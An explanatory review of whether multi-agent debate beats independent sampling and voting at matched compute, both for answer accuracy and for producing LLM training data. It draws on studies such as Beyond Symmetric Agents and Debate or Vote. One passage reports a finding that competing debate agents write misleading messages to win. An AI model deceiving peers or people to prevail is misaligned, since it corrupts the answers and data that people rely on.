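*Star-Agents* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a system from Huawei, limits the number of model calls by learning which pairs of models produce good examples. In each pair, one model rewrites an instruction and the other writes the response. Running all ten pairs on each of 70,000 items would take a lot of compute, so the system samples a few. Examples score higher if a judge rates them well and if they are hard for a small model but manageable for a larger one. A pair that produces a high-scoring example becomes more likely to be sampled again. The sampling probability for a pair of Mistral and ChatGPT rose from about 10% to 30%, while that for Phi-2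 and ChatGPT fell almost to zero.

The ablation, on a model with only a billion parameters, shows that varied data from weaker models helped only when it was filtered. The original data gave an average score of 3.73 on three chat benchmarks. Mixed data chosen at random lowered it to 3.62. Selecting the best examples raised it to 3.97, and shifting calls towards the successful pairs raised it to 4.17.

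Laboratories have used revision in much larger datasets. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes 50 types of synthetic data, totalling about 400 billion tokens, for a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model. In one method, a model criticises and improves its own output against a rubric for reasoning and accuracy, and programs test the code. A survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), calls these workflows multi-agent, though this step is closer to self-revision. The survey puts the training at 21 days on 1,920 H100 chips, or about 968,000 GPU-hours. At the token price from AutoSFT, 400 billion tokens would cost about $146,000, excluding prompts, drafts and critiques. Prices in 2024 were probably much higher.

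Later reports emphasize the teacher model and mechanical checks more. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes experiments that switched to a stronger teacher, OpenAI's o3-mini, and to longer responses. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes gathering coding data by running several agent programs, including OpenHands and Claude Code, then applying strict rules to remove failed tasks, malformed tool calls and runs that did not end properly.

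*CUA-Gym* (2026), which builds practice tasks for agents that operate a computer, comes closer to a debate. A generator writes programs that set up a task's starting state and its solved state. A discriminator, which cannot see those programs, writes a third program to score the result. The scoring program runs on both states, and the discriminator sends feedback until five conditions hold or the agents reach the round limit. Because the programs have to work, the agents cannot settle a task just by persuading each other, but they can still misread it in the same way.

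The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that data for skills like planning and tool use increasingly depends on such coordinated work. Producing this data can cost as much as training on it. In *RODS* (2026), which creates new tool-use problems while a model trains, generation and training each took 448 A100 GPU-hours. The paper argues that this is worthwhile because about 800 active examples matched the results of pipelines with 17,000. In *AutoSFT*, each round used $95 of tokens and about 6.5 GPU-hours of training and testing, so the data costs more than the GPU time unless a GPU rents for over $14 an hour.

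## Debate against independent samples at the same cost

Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine responses. The same model could instead answer the question nine times independently, and a vote or a judge could pick the result. A debate that beats a single answer may therefore do so only because it produces more answers. Motger and colleagues found that the most common debate designs spread by convention rather than through systematic comparison. Most studies that give both methods the same compute measure the accuracy of the answers. Very few train one model on debates and another on independent samples that took the same compute to generate.

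### Nine answers against three rounds

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made the comparison with 23 open models from eleven developers, ranging from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. They chose small models because a frontier model already solves nearly all of the test questions, which leaves little for debate to improve. Each model answered 100 questions on each of four tests and wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists. The table gives average accuracy in percent and, for biographies, the share of checkable claims that a reference article supports.

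| Test | One agent | Nine samples | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 64.6 | 55.6 | 51.8 |

Debate and voting tie on the first three tests, and voting does better on commonsense questions. Both usually beat a single agent, though part of that gain probably comes from getting a readable answer more often. For example, one small Llama model alone scored 17% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

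The debates and the votes produced about the same number of tokens. But debaters also reread one another's text, so a debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as a vote and took 1.6 times as long. If reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, a debate costs roughly 1.7 times as much as a vote. A vote at the same price as a debate would have about 15 samples.

Nearly all of the benefit of debating came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed strength, a vote on the first answers was right 84.6% of the time. One exchange raised that to 87.2%, and three more rounds left it between 87.0% and 87.5%. Revising changed 7.6% of the agents' answers from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Independent samples improved accuracy just as much for the same number of responses.

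Ferreira and colleagues corrected two technical limits that had distorted the comparison. Five models wrote such long reasoning that the debate no longer fitted in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. This made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting across the whole pool, and a larger window cut the gap to 0.1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a limit on reasoning length made debate look better. It cut off independent samples mid-solution, while debaters could finish by building on a peer's conclusion. Debate led by 3.2 points with the limit but trailed by 0.6 without it.

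The corrected science test also provides the best argument that debate could save compute. The debaters typically wrote 0.6 times as many tokens as the nine samples contained, because they stopped reasoning early once they had read a peer's answer. But they also had to read prompts of up to 112,000 tokens in the third round. Agents that shared only short solutions might match the vote with less total compute, but the study did not test this.

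We can learn little from the large gap on biographies because the nine-sample score pools claims from nine drafts, while the debate score pools claims from three. Nine drafts by one model should be no more accurate on average than one draft, and Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that pooling explains part of the margin. A developer needs one good biography to train on, but the test did not include a step to select one.

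Other studies also found that the difference is small. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly ahead of voting on average, because losses on some questions offset wins on others. Using models from 2023, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues found in *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) that debates did not reliably beat a self-consistency vote. However, debate could beat every other method they tried when they adjusted how readily the agents agreed. This tuning requires questions with known answers, and a fair test would tune the other methods as carefully.

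### Personas and mixed models at the same budget

Ferreira and colleagues expected debate to work better with more varied agents. To measure how varied a team of personas was, they converted each persona's description into a vector using the debating model's own internal representation. They then calculated

$$D = \det(S)$$

where $S$ is the matrix of similarities between the vectors. $D$ is 0 if two personas have the same vector and 1 if all the vectors are at right angles. For each model, they ran eleven teams of three, from the most alike to the most different.

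The most similar personas lowered accuracy the most, by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on commonsense questions compared with a debate without personas. The most varied teams recovered part of this loss, such as 2.9 points on MMLU, so variety helped slightly but not enough to offset the harm from using personas. The study's characters are deliberately odd, so the result is weaker evidence about plain job prompts like CoEvol's.

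The study compared debates within 80 teams of three different models with votes over nine samples from the same three models. The debates scored 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, and a second set of questions gave a similar gap. Teams made up only of strong models scored 0.4 points higher by debating than by voting, while some teams with weaker members scored two to three points lower. Debating also beat voting by 2.8 points on MMLU for five-agent teams in which the weakest of four models appeared twice. With this many comparisons, a few such exceptions could be due to chance.

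Mixing models helped, but the debate was unnecessary. In 19 cases, a debating team beat its best member by at least ten points on a knowledge test. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for a vote among the same models. Ferreira and colleagues cite *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) for two earlier findings: mixing models is the explanation for debate's gains with the most consistently positive results, and debates between copies of one model often fail to beat a vote at a matched budget. Their own results suggest that those gains come from having several models and not from the exchange.

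### Why debate might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical reason to expect a tie. Their argument has three premises:

1. **Random answers.** An agent assigns a weight to each possible answer. It gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight.
2. **Counting.** After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. The reasoning in the responses has no effect.
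3. **Equal beliefs.** The agents whose answers it reads have, on average, the same belief in the right answer as it does. This holds when identical copies all read one another.

Let $A$ be an agent's total weight, $p$ the share on the right answer, and $n$ the number of answers it reads. On average, $np$ of those answers are right, so the expected new belief is

$$E[p_{\text{new}}] = \frac{Ap + np}{A + n} = p$$

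Suppose each of five agents starts with a total weight of 10, of which 6 is on the right answer. On average, three of the five give the right answer, and the new belief is 9/15, still 60%. If all five are right, it rises to 73%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 40%. Averaged over all outcomes, the belief stays at 60%, which makes this process a martingale.

The result concerns each agent's belief, but a vote can be more accurate than any of its voters. If there are two possible answers and each agent is right 60% of the time, the majority of five independent answers is right 68.3% of the time, and the majority of 21 is right about 83% of the time. Debate does not add to this effect. In the five-agent example, one round of debate lowers the vote's accuracy slightly, to 67.5%, because all five agents have updated on the same lucky or unlucky set of answers.

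Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and of Llama-3.1-8B, both now old and small, on seven sets of questions.

| Model | One agent | Two rounds of debate | Vote on the first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 72.4% |

The vote won with only five responses per question, while the debate used 15. With Qwen, though, the vote's whole lead came from arithmetic and GSM8K, and the debate scored about a point higher on the other five tests.

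The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat over the rounds on most tests, as the argument implies. But the Qwen agents' average fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81%, while the debating agents averaged 54% in the first recorded round, so reading one another's answers apparently made them worse. Under the theorem, accuracy can rise or fall by chance, but it should not decline consistently.

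The method used to extract answers can also determine whether debate or voting scores higher. With an older study's extraction method, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and voting scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues had every agent state its final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%. Some early gains credited to debate may therefore have come from making answers easier to extract.

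### When an agent can check the evidence

The counting premise fails if an agent can tell a good argument from a bad one. A critic that runs code, for example, can give one correct answer more weight than three wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues add this to the model as an extra weight $W$ for evidence, of which $W_{\text{right}}$ goes to the right answer. Belief in the right answer then rises only if

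$$\frac{W_{\text{right}}}{W} > p$$

In the earlier example, three right answers out of five put 9 of the 15 units of weight on the right answer, so belief in it is 60%. If a check adds 5 units and puts 4 of them on the right answer, belief rises to 13/20, or 65%. If it puts only 2 there, belief falls to 55%. The check raises belief in the right answer only if it favours that answer more strongly than the group already does, which fits the debate benefit condition from the data-cleaning study.

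Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models respond to the content of an argument. They took saved debates that contained both right and wrong answers and changed only the reasoning that a model read from its peers. With every stated answer removed, correct reasoning moved Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B further towards the right answer than wrong reasoning of the same length. This held on both sets of test questions, so these models do more than count answers. In a separate comparison, an older 3B Qwen model gained little from debating, while Qwen3-4B gained steadily, so the counting premise may describe weaker models better.

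Debate's benefit is less certain when the budgets match. Zhao and colleagues compared debate, with a budget of four agents over five rounds, to a vote among 20 samples. Ordinary debate averaged 74.8% with Qwen3-4B, against 71.6% for the vote, and 60.1% with OLMo-3-7B, against 58.2%. But most of Qwen's lead comes from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead is 0.8 points. OLMo did worse with debate on both mathematics tests.

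Debate should help with logic puzzles, since agents can check each claim against the others. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth; knaves, who always lie; and spies, who may do either. Three agents of different strength discussed one character at a time to try to work out everyone's role. The share of puzzles they solved rose from 17% to 69% with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight.

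These gains are far larger than any in the matched comparisons, but the baseline, a vote on the agents' first answers, is weak. With four characters, the vote was only half as accurate as the average agent, probably because the weaker agents outvoted the strongest. The debate also takes about 30 model calls for four characters and 54 for eight, while the vote takes three. A developer could instead draw samples until a program finds one that fits the characters' statements, but Wu and colleagues' main comparison does not include this option.

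Their records show that a good debate requires agents to abandon a wrong majority. Cases in which an agent did so contributed most to final accuracy, but they were rare. Agents that started in a wrong majority ended up with the right role in 34% of cases with the best model and 3.6% with the worst. Better incentives may also help. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that competing agents write misleading messages to win, while agents that seek consensus drop useful disagreements too early. The paper's collaborative rules, which encourage truthful and informative messages, beat earlier debate methods at detecting errors.

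Open-ended answers are harder to vote on, and repeated samples may all share the same fault. Asad and colleagues found that self-critique produced more unsafe responses than debate, even when self-critique had extra revisions and the same budget of written tokens. When they drew several samples per prompt, error rates stayed near 30% even if one safe sample was enough for the prompt to count as safe. However, self-critique with human-written rules beat debate on the same benchmark, so good instructions may help more than either use of the extra compute.

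### From better answers to better training data

Results on answer accuracy apply most directly to consensus labels, because a label is a final answer. If a vote is as accurate as a debate, it gives equally good labels for fewer tokens. Other kinds of training data depend on qualities that accuracy doesn't measure.

One measure is how many questions yield a correct solution to train on. Zhao and colleagues ran debates between four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B on 300 questions.

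| Stage of the debate | Vote is right | At least one agent is right |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 72.3% | 84.0% |
| After round three | 75.7% | 77.7% |
| After round five | 76.3% | 76.3% |

The debate improved the group's answer but lost some correct answers that only a minority of agents held. A developer would prefer the final answers if there is no answer key, but the first answers are a better source when there is one, because they include a correct solution to 84% of the questions. A developer who runs a debate should therefore keep the text from every round.

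The strongest result in *Debate or Vote* also depends on an answer key. Choi and colleagues tested an ideal debate in which any agent that gives the right answer keeps it. With Qwen2.5-7B, this debate averaged 82.9% after five rounds, six points above the plain vote. But anyone with the key could also pick the right answers directly from independent samples. In the versions that need no key, agents tend to keep or copy the majority's answer, and none of these versions averaged higher than the vote.

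Independent samples also supply more preference pairs. If nine samples split six to three, MACA's pairing method gives 18 pairs, compared with at most two from the last round of a three-agent debate. The debate pairs may still be better, since MACA's debate labels beat first-round votes. However, its debates involved generating twice as many responses.

Independent sampling cannot produce a revision written in reply to an objection. Qian recorded one such revision in a debate on the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Two models, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra, completely disagreed with the claim, but Terra challenged two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections, kept its answer and rewrote its explanation.

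If a debate changed an agent's explanation but not its answer, the training set would contain a different explanation, but a test of final answers would show no change. This was the usual pattern in Qian's debates. Agents switched their chosen option in only 4 to 5% of turns, and the probability they gave it hardly changed. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models Qian measured, was less consistent in supporting its earlier reasoning. After a peer's objection, it lowered its rating of its own earlier text from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Qian did not test whether the new explanations were better.

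CoEvol and DebaTune train on long answers, so results from multiple-choice tests are weak evidence about them. A fair comparison would have a judge pick the best of several independent drafts, but there is little evidence on how well that works for long answers. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on questions with known answers, adding a judge to the vote on the agents' first answers raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. Two or three rounds of debate raised it by about two more points, but used more compute than the judge alone.

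Developers who want to teach a model to revise its work need transcripts, and useful ones take many responses to produce. At the rates Ferreira and colleagues measured, debate produces one correction for about every 40 responses. It also changes roughly one right answer to a wrong one for every two corrections, and without an answer key a developer cannot easily tell which changes are corrections.

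Few studies directly test whether debates produce better training data than independent samples when compute is equal. The closest test is in *Learning from Self-Debate*, which compared reinforcement learning on debates with ordinary reinforcement learning. A model trained on debates for 125 steps used less total compute than a baseline trained for 200 steps and scored higher. But the score measured accuracy in a five-agent debate, the task that this training prepares a model for. Subramaniam and colleagues compared debate data with data from independent votes, but did not match the compute.

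No published experiment appears to train one copy of a model on debate data and another on independent samples generated with the same number of tokens, and then have each answer alone. This test would be easy to add to most of these systems. For instance, one CoEvol iteration uses eight calls. Two of them could produce new rewrites and four could compare each rewrite with the best answer so far, in both orders, leaving two calls unused.
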